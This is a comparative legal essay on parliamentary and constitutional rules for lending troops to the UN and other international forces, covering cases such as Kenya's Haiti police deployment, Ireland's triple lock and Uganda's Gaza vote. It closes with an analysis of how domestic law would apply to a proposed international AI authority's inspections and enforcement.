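China's constitution gives the National People's Congress, its legislature, the power to decide on war and peace. When the Congress is not in session, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war, including to meet a treaty obligation of common defence against aggression. Peacekeeping falls under neither power, and no provision of the constitution or the National Defence Law requires either body to vote on it. The defence law, as revised in December 2020, allows the state to use its armed forces abroad for UN peacekeeping, among other purposes.

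China's more detailed rules come from the military itself. In March 2012 Hu Jintao, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, issued trial regulations on the army's role in UN peacekeeping. The leaders who decide on a deployment can therefore also change its rules, much as an American president can rewrite a directive.

China has greatly changed its contribution to UN peacekeeping without asking its legislature. For years it sent mainly engineers, medical staff and transport units. In 2013 it sent troops to guard the UN mission in Mali, and soon afterwards it sent an infantry battalion of 700 to South Sudan. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised a standby force of 8,000 for UN peacekeeping. This somewhat resembles the arrangement described in Article 43, but China kept the right to refuse any particular request.

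### South Korea: a ceiling that does not replace the vote

Article 60 of South Korea's constitution gives the National Assembly the right to consent to sending armed forces abroad. Consent can take months, which is a problem when the UN wants troops quickly. The Act on Participation in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations, passed at the end of 2009 and in force from 2010, was meant to speed up the process.

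Under the Act the government may reach a provisional agreement with the UN to send units, up to a total of 1,000 troops including those already on UN missions. Four conditions apply:

- the host country has consented;
- the deployment is for no more than a year;
- the work is non-military, such as relief or reconstruction, or is unlikely to involve fighting;
- the UN has asked for troops quickly.

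South Korea's government can agree provisional terms with the UN for sending up to 1,000 soldiers, and can have units trained and waiting, but the National Assembly must still consent before they leave. If it refuses, the provisional agreement lapses and the UN has to find troops elsewhere.

### Consent given in advance

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, has given the government standing authorisation to deploy up to 3,000 people for peacekeeping by the UN or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to *Parliamentary Oversight of International Operations* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023). Section 7 of the American Act is a smaller authorisation of the same kind.

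Sweden's constitution also lets the government send forces to fulfil an international obligation that the Riksdag has approved. Two commissions that worked on the text explained that this meant the sort of obligation that might arise under Article 43. The effect would be the same as under section 6 of the American Act.

Estonia gives its consent closer to the event. Before an Estonian unit begins a stand-by period with an international rapid reaction force, the parliament votes on the organisation it will join and the number of soldiers. The unit can then go if a crisis breaks out during that period. Members know which force the soldiers are joining and roughly when they might be called, but not where they might be sent. This solves much of the problem Nolte saw in the German rule, because the other countries in the force learn of a refusal before they depend on the unit.

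The legislature's control under these authorisations comes mostly from the limits written into them. A ceiling on troop numbers limits the size of the commitment, but 500 soldiers can be in far more danger on one mission than 3,000 on another, so a restriction to peacekeeping probably protects a legislature better. An expiry date requires the government to seek fresh approval to continue. Russia's authorisation of 2009 has neither a ceiling nor an expiry date, and it lets the President decide terms that a legislature would normally want to set.

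Because an Article 43 agreement would be a treaty, the legislatures of all five states would have a larger role in it than in most peacekeeping missions. In France, Russia and South Korea, parliament would have to approve it. In China, approval would probably fall to the Standing Committee. In Britain, the government would normally have to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and under a 2010 act the Commons could block ratification by repeatedly voting against it. A British government could more easily avoid a parliamentary decision by lending the same troops one mission at a time.

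### What the surveys count

Wagner and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these rules. They covered 49 democracies between 1989 and 2004, including only countries that had armed forces and scored 9 or 10 on Polity IV, a widely used scale of how democratic a state is. For each country and year, they asked whether parliament could veto a deployment before the troops left. They looked at practice as well as legal texts and allowed for minor exceptions.

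Twenty-one of the 49 parliaments had such a veto at some point, and in any one year the share was between 30% and 38%. The survey counted Britain, France and the United States as having none. Governments nearly always followed their own rules. The survey found only one clear violation, in 2004, when Chile sent troops to Haiti without the parliamentary approval its law required.

The survey found no general movement towards parliamentary control. Only Cyprus introduced a parliamentary veto. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia reduced parliamentary control around the time they joined NATO, mostly by exempting operations run by NATO or other international bodies. The survey suggests that pressure from the alliance may explain this, or that governments used the occasion to free themselves from parliament, but it does not settle the question.

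In *Parlamentsvorbehalt oder Exekutivprivileg?*, Peters and Wagner used the same data to ask why the rules differ. They attributed most of the variation to levels of external threat and past experience of war. Democracies in the British constitutional tradition usually have no parliamentary veto, although Papua New Guinea does.

The authors accept that their yes-or-no coding leaves out a lot, including budgets, later votes and the right to recall troops. It also doesn't record who may command soldiers, only who may send them, which limits its use for studying troops lent to the UN. Russia, China and South Korea are not in the sample. Russia shows why the authors kept to democracies, since its Federation Council would pass their test on paper although the House of Commons fails it.

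The more recent survey by Jasutis and colleagues covers 30 states, most of them in NATO, and lists 20 as requiring parliamentary authorisation in advance. Much of the apparent increase since 2004 comes from looser counting. The 20 include France, where parliament votes after four months, and the United States, because of the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. They also include Hungary, which the earlier survey counted as a "no" because Hungary exempts NATO and EU operations. Finnish law requires the government to consult parliament. Wagner and colleagues counted this as a veto because governments treat it as one, whereas the later survey lists it only as consultation. Spain's change is more genuine, because a 2005 law introduced a vote on most operations abroad.

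Pavlopoulos (2026), in *War Powers and Political Representation*, sorts constitutions by when the legislature must act. France is his clearest case of approval afterwards, and Britain the classic case of no explicit rule. His examples of prior approval rest on clauses about war or a state of defence, which are a poor guide to the rules on peacekeeping. For instance, the German constitutional article he cites does not give the Bundestag its vote on missions abroad. Wagner and colleagues found several countries, including Australia and Poland, where parliament could declare war but could not veto any other use of the armed forces.

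### Law and willingness

In a later study, summarised by Jasutis and colleagues, Wagner compared 25 to 35 countries across five military missions and found modest evidence that those with a parliamentary veto were less likely to take part. The effect varied by mission and could disappear where governments saw taking part as a test of loyalty to an ally, as in Iraq.

Among these five states, the strictness of the law poorly predicts which ones contribute troops. South Korea has the strictest rule, yet its National Assembly has repeatedly renewed contingents in Lebanon and South Sudan. China requires no legislative vote and had more than 2,000 people in UN missions in 2020, the most of any permanent member of the Security Council. Russia had fewer than 100, although approval from its upper house has never been hard to obtain.

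Britain is the clearest case because its law stayed the same while its policy changed. In 1995 it had several thousand soldiers under UN command in Bosnia. Most moved to NATO command at the end of that year, and no British government has since offered the UN nearly as many. Ministers could have done so at any time without asking Parliament, but they preferred to send soldiers with NATO or American-led coalitions.

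## 2023–2026: Kenya, Ireland and Uganda apply their rules

Between 2023 and 2026 the governments of Kenya, Ireland and Uganda wanted to send personnel abroad, but domestic rules restricted each of them. Kenya's High Court blocked a police deployment that parliament had approved. Irish law ruled out any sizeable mission without a UN mandate, and the government spent much of 2026 trying to repeal that condition. Uganda's parliament approved sending troops to Gaza in a single sitting.

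None of these disputes was about serving under a UN commander. Kenya itself led the mission to Haiti, an American general was to lead the force in Gaza, and the Irish argument came to be mainly about what would replace a UN force in Lebanon.

### Kenya: police are not "forces"

In July 2023 Kenya offered to lead a multinational mission against armed gangs in Haiti and send 1,000 police officers. On 2 October the Security Council authorised the mission for an initial 12 months. Four days later Ekuru Aukot, an opposition politician, went to the High Court with a colleague and their party, Thirdway Alliance, to stop it.

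Despite the court's suspension of the deployment, Kenya's National Security Council, made up of the President, senior ministers and the security chiefs, decided on 13 October to deploy the police and sent the decision to parliament. Parliament approved it on 16 November, a few hours before the court extended the suspension to late January, according to JURIST's *Government deployment of Kenyan police to gang-plagued Haiti provokes debate, division* (2023).

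Article 240(8) of Kenya's constitution lets the National Security Council deploy "national forces" abroad for peace operations if parliament approves. In *Aukot & 2 others v National Security Council & 5 others* (2024), the government argued that this term covered all three of the country's security organs: the Defence Forces, the National Intelligence Service and the National Police Service. Justice Mwita of the High Court held that it covered only the military. He reasoned that the constitution calls one of the three organs a force and the other two services, and that drafters who meant all three could easily have written "national security organs". He also pointed out that parliament had repeated the wording of Article 240(8) in the Defence Forces Act but not in the laws on the police and the intelligence service.

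Aukot had asked for more than this. He argued that Kenyan police could never serve abroad, because the constitution says that the service functions throughout Kenya. The judge read that phrase as meaning only that the police cover the whole country and not just some regions. Officers can go abroad, he held, but only under Part XIV of the National Police Service Act, which works in three steps:

1. The President must be satisfied that the other country has a law with provisions reciprocal to Kenya's, and must declare it a reciprocating country in the official gazette.
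2. That country's government must apply for help.
3. The President may then order officers there to assist its police in a temporary emergency.

Nobody disputed that Kenya and Haiti had no such arrangement, so on 26 January 2024 Judge Mwita declared the deployment unlawful. Parliament's approval did not make it lawful, because parliament had used the procedure for soldiers, and neither did the Security Council's resolution. Mwita called leading the mission a great honour and accepted that Kenya had an obligation to join other nations in assisting Haiti, but he held that it had to do so within its own law.

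The textual reasoning is hard to fault, but the result is strange. The government could have sent an infantry battalion to Port-au-Prince with the same parliamentary vote, although police were better suited to the work and less likely to alarm anyone. Part XIV also fits a UN-authorised mission badly. Parliament seems to have written it for countries that lend each other officers, whereas Haiti was asking for help because its own police could not cope.

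The judge's order prohibited deployment "otherwise than in compliance with" Part XIV, so the government could still send the police if it met the Act's conditions. It first announced that it would challenge the verdict, as DW's *Kenya court ruling forbids planned Haiti police deployment* reported, but it also signed an agreement with Haiti on 1 March 2024.

Aukot and his colleague sued again in May, arguing that the agreement was in contempt of the January order. The court set a hearing for 12 June, according to JURIST's *Kenya court orders service of lawsuit opposing police deployment to Haiti* (2024). Their argument had merit, because the Act requires a Haitian law with reciprocal provisions and a notice in the gazette, and an agreement between two governments is not obviously either. But the Law Society of Kenya, which had supported much of their first case, had said that a bilateral treaty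 was the way to put the reciprocal arrangement into effect.

The first officers landed in Haiti on 25 June 2024, five months after the ruling. The ruling caused only part of that delay, because Kenya also paused after the Haitian prime minister's resignation in March. Amending Part XIV would have been a cleaner solution. The judge had found no constitutional bar to sending police abroad, and parliament, which had already voted for the mission, could have changed an ordinary statute to allow it.

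### Ireland: the origins of the triple lock

Ireland does not belong to any military alliance and has taken part in UN peacekeeping since 1958. Under a rule known as the triple lock, the state may send more than 12 soldiers to an international force only with a government decision, a vote of the Dáil and a UN mandate.

Irish media date the triple lock differently. Echo Live's *Committee calls for clarity on Government proposals to change triple lock* dates it to 1960, and Hot Press' *Triple Lock reform legislation set to get formal approval today* (2026) to 2001. The legal requirement comes from a Defence Act of 1960, which let Irish contingents join forces that the UN had established and required a Dáil vote to send more than 12 people. The political pledge followed a referendum in June 2001, when Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty, partly because they feared being drawn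 into a European army. The government then promised to send troops abroad only with UN, government and Dáil approval, and voters accepted the treaty in October 2002.

A second Defence Act, in 2006, loosened the UN condition so that the Security Council or the General Assembly only had to authorise, endorse or otherwise sanction a force, not establish it. An Irish battalion can therefore serve under an EU or NATO general if the mission has a UN mandate, but it cannot join an international force that lacks a mandate, even one commanded by an Irish general.

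The Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, can remove the triple lock by an ordinary majority because the lock is in statute and not in the constitution. Opposition parties want a referendum. They argued in a Dáil debate that voters should decide whether to remove a measure introduced to win their support for the Nice and Lisbon treaties (Oireachtas, 2025). The argument is strong as a matter of political good faith, but it creates no legal duty to hold a referendum, because the voters were approving European treaties and not the Defence Acts.

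### What the Irish bill would change

The Irish government published the *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) on 16 June 2026. The bill would repeal the Acts of 1960 and 2006 and let Irish troops join any "relevant international force". The UN, the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or "any other regional arrangement or body" would have to sanction the force, and any such other body would have to operate consistently with the UN Charter and international law. The force would also have to be for peacekeeping, peace enforcement or conflict prevention, in keeping with the Charter's principles.

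The bill does not specify who decides whether a body or a mission meets these tests. In practice the government would decide, together with the Dáil where a vote was needed. The definition looks wide enough to include NATO, though the bill states that it does not authorise Ireland to join any organisation it does not already belong to.

The bill would also weaken the requirement for Dáil approval. The government could send a contingent of up to 50 without a Dáil vote, which the Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes as a platoon with support such as communications and transport. The limit applies to each contingent rather than to the total force, so the bill's wording would apparently allow the government to send two contingents of 50 to the same mission without a vote. The minister would have to tell a parliamentary committee about these small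 deployments as soon as reasonably practicable, which could well be after the soldiers had left.

A committee of both houses had examined the draft in 2025 and made 27 recommendations. According to RTÉ's *Calls for more safeguards on deployment of Irish troops*, the committee took no view on whether the triple lock should be removed, but it wanted an independent body to carry out a legal review of deployments. It also wanted both the defence and foreign affairs committees to have oversight if the threshold rose to 50.

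### Lebanon and the veto

The government's main complaint is that any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a mandate and so keep Irish soldiers at home. The defence minister, Helen McEntee, called this "not acceptable" in the Government of Ireland's *Minister's speech from debate on the Seanad Private Members' Motion* (2026). She also told her cabinet colleagues that Ireland's recent withdrawal from Operation IRINI, the EU's naval operation off Libya, underlined the need for the bill, according to RTÉ's *Legislation to remove Triple Lock expected to be enacted*.

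McEntee had a stronger example in Lebanon, where UNIFIL, the UN force there since 1978, was due to end in December 2026. Ireland had sent 344 soldiers to it in May. At the start of September the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, said that without the Security Council's backing Ireland "would not be in a position to participate in any post-UNIFIL force". Hanad (2026), in *Taoiseach*, also quotes a spokesperson for McEntee, who said that Ireland might be able to take part if the law changed. Other EU states were discussing how to support Lebanon after UNIFIL, and McEntee wanted Irish peacekeepers to stay. Under the existing law, they would have had to leave without the Council's backing, even if the Dáil had voted unanimously to keep them there.

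Opponents answer that the law already lets the government avoid the veto, because a General Assembly mandate is enough and no state has a veto in the Assembly. *Government's determination to abolish Triple Lock must be strongly resisted* (2026), a statement by the opposition Social Democrats, accuses the government of complaining that it cannot act when it has not tried this route. The remarks on Lebanon partly support this, since both Martin and the spokesperson talked only about the Security Council.

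The opposition is right about the law. The 2006 Act requires only the UN's endorsement, though getting it from the General Assembly could be difficult. The Assembly decides important questions of peace and security by a two-thirds majority, and it has not set up an armed force since the early 1960s. But a resolution supporting a European force that Lebanon had invited would be much easier to pass than one creating a new UN force, and the government never showed that it could not get a resolution of support.

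The two sides also mean different things by neutrality. Cormac Devlin, a government TD (member of the Dáil), said that the bill changed nothing because Ireland would still not join a military alliance. For many of the bill's opponents, neutrality also means staying out of operations that the UN has not approved. A UN mandate is an imperfect test of that, because the Security Council can authorise a war, as it did against Iraq in 1990. These opponents value the mandate mainly because it is the only one of the three required approvals that an Irish government with a majority cannot secure by itself, and the government objects to it for much the same reason.

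### A bill still in progress

On 21 October 2026 the Dáil approved the bill in principle by 79 votes to 71, after a debate that the opposition accused the government of cutting short. WorldbyStorm (2026), in *79 votes to 71 in Dáil vote on changing Triple Lock*, called this hardly a ringing endorsement, because the two main government parties had 86 TDs between them. The headline of Burne (2026), *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*, was premature, because this was only the second stage and the bill still had to go through committee.

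The more serious challenge came from the government's side. On 18 November Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister from Fianna Fáil, the larger of the two governing parties, submitted an amendment with several colleagues' support. It would have required approval from the General Assembly but not the Security Council, according to Loughlin (2026), in *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*.

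O'Dea's amendment would have removed the veto and kept an outside check, so it fully met the government's stated objection. McEntee replied that the bill would not change in a way that "ties our hands", as reported in The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill won't change in a way that 'ties our hands'* (2026). This suggests that the government also wanted to be free of the Assembly's check. It may have had good reason, since a two-thirds majority can take time to secure, but that reason is separate from its objection to the permanent members' vetoes.

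On 3 December O'Dea said that forthcoming amendments to the bill had reassured him and that he would support it, according to The Irish Times' *O'Dea confirms he will support Government's plan to overhaul triple lock* (2026). McNally (2026), in *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill*, reported that 12 of the party's TDs would vote for it. The triple lock was still law at that point, and UNIFIL was due to close that month.

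### Uganda: approval in one sitting

Article 210 of Uganda's constitution requires Parliament to make laws regulating the army, including the deployment of troops abroad, but does not itself require a vote on each deployment. Parliament made such a law in the Uganda People's Defence Forces Act. Section 38 makes peace-support deployments subject to Parliament's approval, and section 39 provides for an agreement on the troops' legal status.

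In July 2026 President Trump sent emissaries to ask President Museveni for troops for the International Stabilization Force in Gaza. Security Council Resolution 2803 authorized the force in November 2025, though some reports give a different resolution number. The resolution puts the force under a general acceptable to the Board of Peace, a transitional body that Trump chairs. The Associated Press's *Uganda approves sending troops for international force in Gaza* (2026) identifies the commander as Major General Jasper Jeffers, an American, and gives a planned strength of 20,000. Morocco had also pledged troops.

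The defence minister, Kiryowa Kiwanuka, asked Parliament for approval on 6 August. By then Ugandan commanders had already held planning meetings with American embassy officials and representatives of the force. The Independent (Kampala)'s *Confirmed* (2026) reports that the motion was missing from the day's order paper, which the deputy speaker, Thomas Tayebwa, admitted was his office's mistake. He let the debate go ahead because government business has priority. When members asked to send the motion to the defence committee, he ruled that nothing in the rules required it.

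Few members opposed peacekeeping itself. Paul Mwiru, the opposition chief whip, said members had received the order paper only hours before and needed time to consult experts. John Baptist Nambeshe wanted reports on the troops already in Somalia, South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo before approving another mission. Joseph Ssewungu complained that the government had not properly briefed members on the size of the contingent, the risks or the national interest. He refused to support the motion "because it is an ambush on us", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Uganda approves plan to deploy army to Gaza*.

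The health minister, Chris Baryomunsi, replied that members, as representatives, should be ready to respond to urgent national matters. But the matter was not very urgent, since the Council had authorised the force nine months earlier and the American request was several weeks old. A week in committee would have done little harm. Tayebwa's rulings may well have been correct, in which case the weakness is in the rules, which let the government choose how much time Parliament gets.

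Serving officers represent the army in Uganda's Parliament, and two of them, Major Generals Henry Masiko and David Gonyi, spoke for the motion.

Parliament approved the deployment the same day. The minister, Kiwanuka, had promised that the troops would stay neutral, protect civilians and follow clear rules of engagement, but Parliament did not make these promises conditions of its approval. More than two weeks later, Kiyingi (2026) pointed out in *A constitutional and strategic audit of Uganda's foreign military missions* that Ugandans still needed to know who would command the troops, when they could use force, how long they would stay and what would lead to their withdrawal. Judging by the minister's conduct, Uganda's law has no list of required details like the one in Germany's Act of 2005.

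### Delay, condition, endorsement

| State | Did the legislature agree? | What else did the law require? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes, on 16 November 2023 | A reciprocal arrangement with Haiti | Delay, then deployment |
| Ireland | Not asked about a force to follow UNIFIL | A UN mandate | No deployment without the mandate |
| Uganda | Yes, on 6 August 2026 | An agreement on the troops' legal status | Endorsement on the day of the request |

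In Kenya and Uganda the legislature voted for what the government wanted, as the Bundestag always has. The Kenyan deployment slowed down because a private citizen, Aukot, could take the government to court and a judge was willing to rule on the case. American courts refused to rule on a similar challenge from Michael New, a soldier who had disobeyed an order. Aukot had disobeyed no order, and Kenya's constitution expressly gives the High Court the job of deciding whether acts of government are constitutional.

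Ireland's UN condition is the strictest of the three because no Irish institution can satisfy it. By December 2026, the government appeared to have the votes to remove the condition.

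## 2023–2026: What domestic law would require before states lent force to an AI authority

Legislatures wrote most of their rules on lending troops with the UN or a military alliance in mind. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed an international AI authority with power to inspect, restrict or stop dangerous AI development. No such authority exists and no state has promised it soldiers, but some proposals are detailed enough to compare with existing law.

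### Who would enforce the proposals

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would halt work on AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until that work can proceed safely. Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

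The main limits are on computing power. States would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and would monitor training above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

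An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and it could act only if both agreed. It would have a technical staff but no soldiers. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

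MIRI's plan leaves armed enforcement entirely to individual states, which would decide when to take Protective Actions and would command their own forces. A state could act without a recommendation from the Council if it had credible evidence of prohibited work and its response was necessary and proportionate. The Council would review the action afterwards.

Other plans rely on civilian officials or economic pressure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and adds one of its own. Under its proposal, a network of AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would oversee training above a computing threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. Some of the proposals it reviews would go further and allow the most advanced training only in a single international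 laboratory.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty that bans superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) suggests that members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation if outsiders tried to build it. A plan for middle powers, summarised on the forum LessWrong by its co-author eva b, starts with export controls and ends with complete economic isolation. Its members would try to pressure the superpowers themselves.

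The US government opposes an international authority over AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). At the same talks, China's President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

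Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps somewhat resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders and some sharing of information, but they are very far from creating a body that could ask for troops.

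### What the UN Participation Act covers

A state could support an AI authority with inspectors, economic pressure or armed force. The UN Participation Act would be of little use for any of these unless the authority worked through the UN.

Section 5 of the U.S. United Nations Participation Act covers only sanctions that the Security Council has ordered, section 6 only agreements with the Council, and section 7 only loans of non-combatants that the UN has requested. If an AI authority had its own treaty and council, none of these sections would apply to its requests. Section 12, as amended, also bars spending the Act's peacekeeping funds on any operation that the Security Council has not expressly authorised.

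The position would be slightly different if the UN created the authority. Section 2 already provides for American representatives in UN bodies dealing with "nuclear energy or disarmament", though it gives those bodies no forces. Section 7 might allow the President to lend military computer specialists as observers if their work was directed to the peaceful settlement of a dispute, but it would not allow him to lend soldiers to seize a data centre by force.

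Economic pressure would be the easiest for the United States to lend, because the President has other powers to apply it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him impose sanctions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, and he can also use export controls. According to Miotti, in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models from the American company Anthropic, which had to disable both. In November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. If an AI authority called for sanctions, a president who agreed could therefore do much of what it asked without a new law, but no statute would oblige him to act.

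Inspectors would also be fairly easy to lend. The 1961 foreign aid law that may have covered American supply troops in Somalia is not limited to the UN, and chip specialists probably fit its wording better than those troops did. The harder legal questions concern foreign inspectors who come to the United States.

The gap in the statutes would not necessarily stop a president from lending armed force to an AI authority. The president could claim, as Truman did in Korea, to be acting under the commander-in-chief power. Congress would need to approve new terms if it wanted the authority to have dependable American support, or wanted to control how presidents gave that support.

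### Treaty or statute

The United States could join an AI authority in two main ways, which senators also compared when they debated Article 43 agreements in 1945. It could join by treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or by what Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, calls a congressional-executive agreement, which requires simple majorities in both houses. For the second route, Senate rules usually also require 60 senators to agree to end debate.

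The treaty route would give the Senate more influence over the terms, because senators can attach conditions to their consent and the President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. They could, for instance, require a vote of Congress before American forces joined any strike on a data centre, a condition similar to Henry Cabot Lodge's reservation to the League Covenant.

But the Senate's consent would probably not be enough to make the agreement work. Many treaty provisions are not self-executing, Mulligan explains. They bind the country internationally, but courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. MIRI's draft would require each member to penalise prohibited research, protect whistleblowers and empower a domestic agency to deal with researchers. The United States would need legislation for most of this, so the House would have a say even if the President had chosen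 a treaty.

A treaty alone would also be a doubtful basis for using force. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president may not infer authority to send troops into hostilities from a treaty unless Congress has passed implementing legislation that specifically authorises sending them. Presidents have often resisted the resolution, but it would give opponents of a deployment a strong argument.

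A single statute could approve the agreement, create the domestic penalties and set the terms for lending troops, so it is the better route for any agreement that involves force. Its drafters could start from section 6 but should also deal with command, which that section leaves out.

A president might try to avoid both routes by making a non-binding arrangement, as Trump and Xi appear to have done on the military use of AI. Such an arrangement can carry political weight, but it does not change anyone's powers under American law, so it could not give foreign inspectors a right to enter a private building.

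### Inspectors inside the United States

MIRI's draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States has joined. The Convention gives every member the right to request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory to settle a question about compliance. Scher and colleagues keep the idea but would require the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory.

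Once the Council approved an inspection, the host state would have to give access within 24 hours. The host state and the state that requested the inspection would both have to accept the inspectors. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year to any one country. While the inspectors waited for access, officials from a member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

International inspections on American soil raise two constitutional objections, whether the site is a chemical plant or a data centre. The first is that the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search private premises if the owner refuses entry. A treaty ranks below the Constitution, so the President and Senate could not remove that protection by ratifying one.

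The simplest solution would be for American officials to ask a judge for a warrant and then accompany the inspectors. They could probably do so within 24 hours, but the Council could act on "credible information", some of which might come from a foreign intelligence service unwilling to show it to an American judge. Congress could reduce this difficulty by making consent to inspection a condition of operating a large cluster of chips, though a company might challenge that in court. American officials could also carry out the searches at the gate, because the draft does not require foreigners to do it.

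The other objection rests on the Appointments Clause. A critic could argue that foreign inspectors would be exercising government power over Americans without being appointed under the Constitution. The Office of Legal Counsel's 1996 opinion suggests an answer, since it held that a foreign general who commands American troops holds no federal office. But the comparison is imperfect, because that general directs soldiers in a mission abroad, while an inspector would be dealing with private citizens at home.

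The objection is weak against inspectors who only collect facts. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would report to the Council, and the US government would then decide what to do about an American company. The objection would be far stronger if a foreign safety institute could order an American company to stop training a model, which is one way to read the proposal from Scholefield and colleagues. Having the American institute issue the order would largely avoid the problem.

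If the authority could give binding orders directly to Norwegian companies, the Storting would have to consent by a three-quarters majority under Article 115 of the constitution. Germany would need a statute under Article 24(1) of the Basic Law to give the authority the same power over German companies. MIRI's draft would probably require neither, because it places its duties on governments, which would then make rules for their own companies.

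### A request for troops within 72 hours

To compare the rules on force, suppose an AI authority has its own treaty, which the United States, Germany, Norway, Japan and Ireland have joined. A country outside the treaty is training a prohibited model in a large data centre and refuses to stop. The Security Council has not acted. The authority asks each of the five members for an infantry company and a 40-person cyber unit, to serve under a commander it chooses and shut down the data centre within 72 hours.

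This authority would be stronger than the one MIRI proposes, which could recommend action but not take command of any state's troops. No state has been asked to lend troops to such an authority, so everything in the table is an inference from the law as of December 2026.

| State | Who would have to consent? | Could it be done in 72 hours? | Legal basis | Who could recall the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
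| United States | The President, on the executive's view; Congress too, on a stricter view | Yes | Commander-in-chief power, or a new act of Congress | The President; Congress could cut off money |
| Germany | The government and the Bundestag | Yes, with the Bundestag voting afterwards if the danger is urgent | Article 24(2) of the Basic Law, if the authority qualifies; Act of 2005 | The government or the Bundestag |
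| Norway | The government; perhaps also the Storting | Probably | Article 25 of the constitution | The government |
| Japan | Nobody could lawfully send the infantry | No | None; Article 9 stands in the way | Does not arise |
| Ireland | The government, the Dáil and the UN | No, without a UN mandate | Defence Acts of 1960 and 2006 | The government |

In the United States, the President could give the order within minutes. His lawyers would cite Korea and later operations as precedents for using force, and the 1996 opinion as support for his right to choose the commander. Opponents could reply that Congress must decide whether to attack another country's territory, and that it has declared war within hours before. The courts would be unlikely to settle the dispute in time, if they agreed to hear it.

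Germany's main difficulty would be whether the AI authority counted as a system of collective security, which the Constitutional Court has said must be strictly committed to keeping the peace. An authority that sent troops to close a data centre before any attack had taken place might not meet that test. If it did not, a vote in the Bundestag could not make the deployment lawful. The need for a parliamentary vote, usually the difficulty in Germany, would matter less here because the government could deploy troops before the vote in an emergency.

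Norway has fewer obstacles. Its government could consult the enlarged committee of the Storting in private and then act, which would suit an operation that depended on surprise. Some lawyers might argue that soldiers directed by a foreign commander were entering the service of a foreign power and so needed the full Storting's consent. It is unclear whether an AI authority would count as a foreign power.

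Japan could not send the infantry under its peacekeeping law, because there would be no ceasefire and no consent from the host country. The 2015 security laws would not help much either, since they depend on an attack, and training an AI model, however dangerous, is not an attack in any ordinary sense.

In Ireland, the lack of a UN mandate would rule out both units, because each has more than 12 members. The government's bill to replace the triple lock might change this, but only if the authority or its mission met the bill's definitions. A worldwide AI authority isn't obviously a "regional arrangement or body" under the bill. If the EU endorsed the operation and the government could describe it as conflict prevention, the cyber unit could go without a Dáil vote, because the bill would raise the threshold for a vote to 50 personnel. The infantry company would still need a vote.

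A Security Council resolution would help in some of these states. It would meet Ireland's UN condition and give Germany a much firmer legal basis, but the operation would still not qualify as peacekeeping under Japanese law. In the United States, it could allow sanctions under section 5, but sections 6 and 7 would still not cover the troops. The Council is also unlikely to act against the most advanced AI developers, because the United States and China both have a veto.

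### Cyber units and laws about sending troops

Most of these laws assume that soldiers travel to where they fight. A cyber unit may be able to disable a foreign data centre without leaving its barracks, so it is uncertain whether a law on sending forces abroad would apply.

In Germany, the Constitutional Court's reasoning in the AWACS case suggests that using soldiers to sabotage a foreign data centre would require a Bundestag vote, because they would be more directly involved in an attack than the unarmed AWACS crews were. But under the court's 2015 ruling on Libya, the Bundestag might never vote on an urgent cyber attack that was over within an hour.

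France's rule would be weaker still, because its parliament votes only on operations that last more than four months. In any country, a right to recall the unit would also help little if the damage was done before the legislature met.

A state that wants its legislature to control cyber operations therefore needs a rule based on their effects rather than on where the soldiers are. For example, a statute could require the legislature's consent before the armed forces disable civilian infrastructure in another country. In an emergency, it could allow a small committee to consent in secret. Norwegian governments already consult such a committee in secret.

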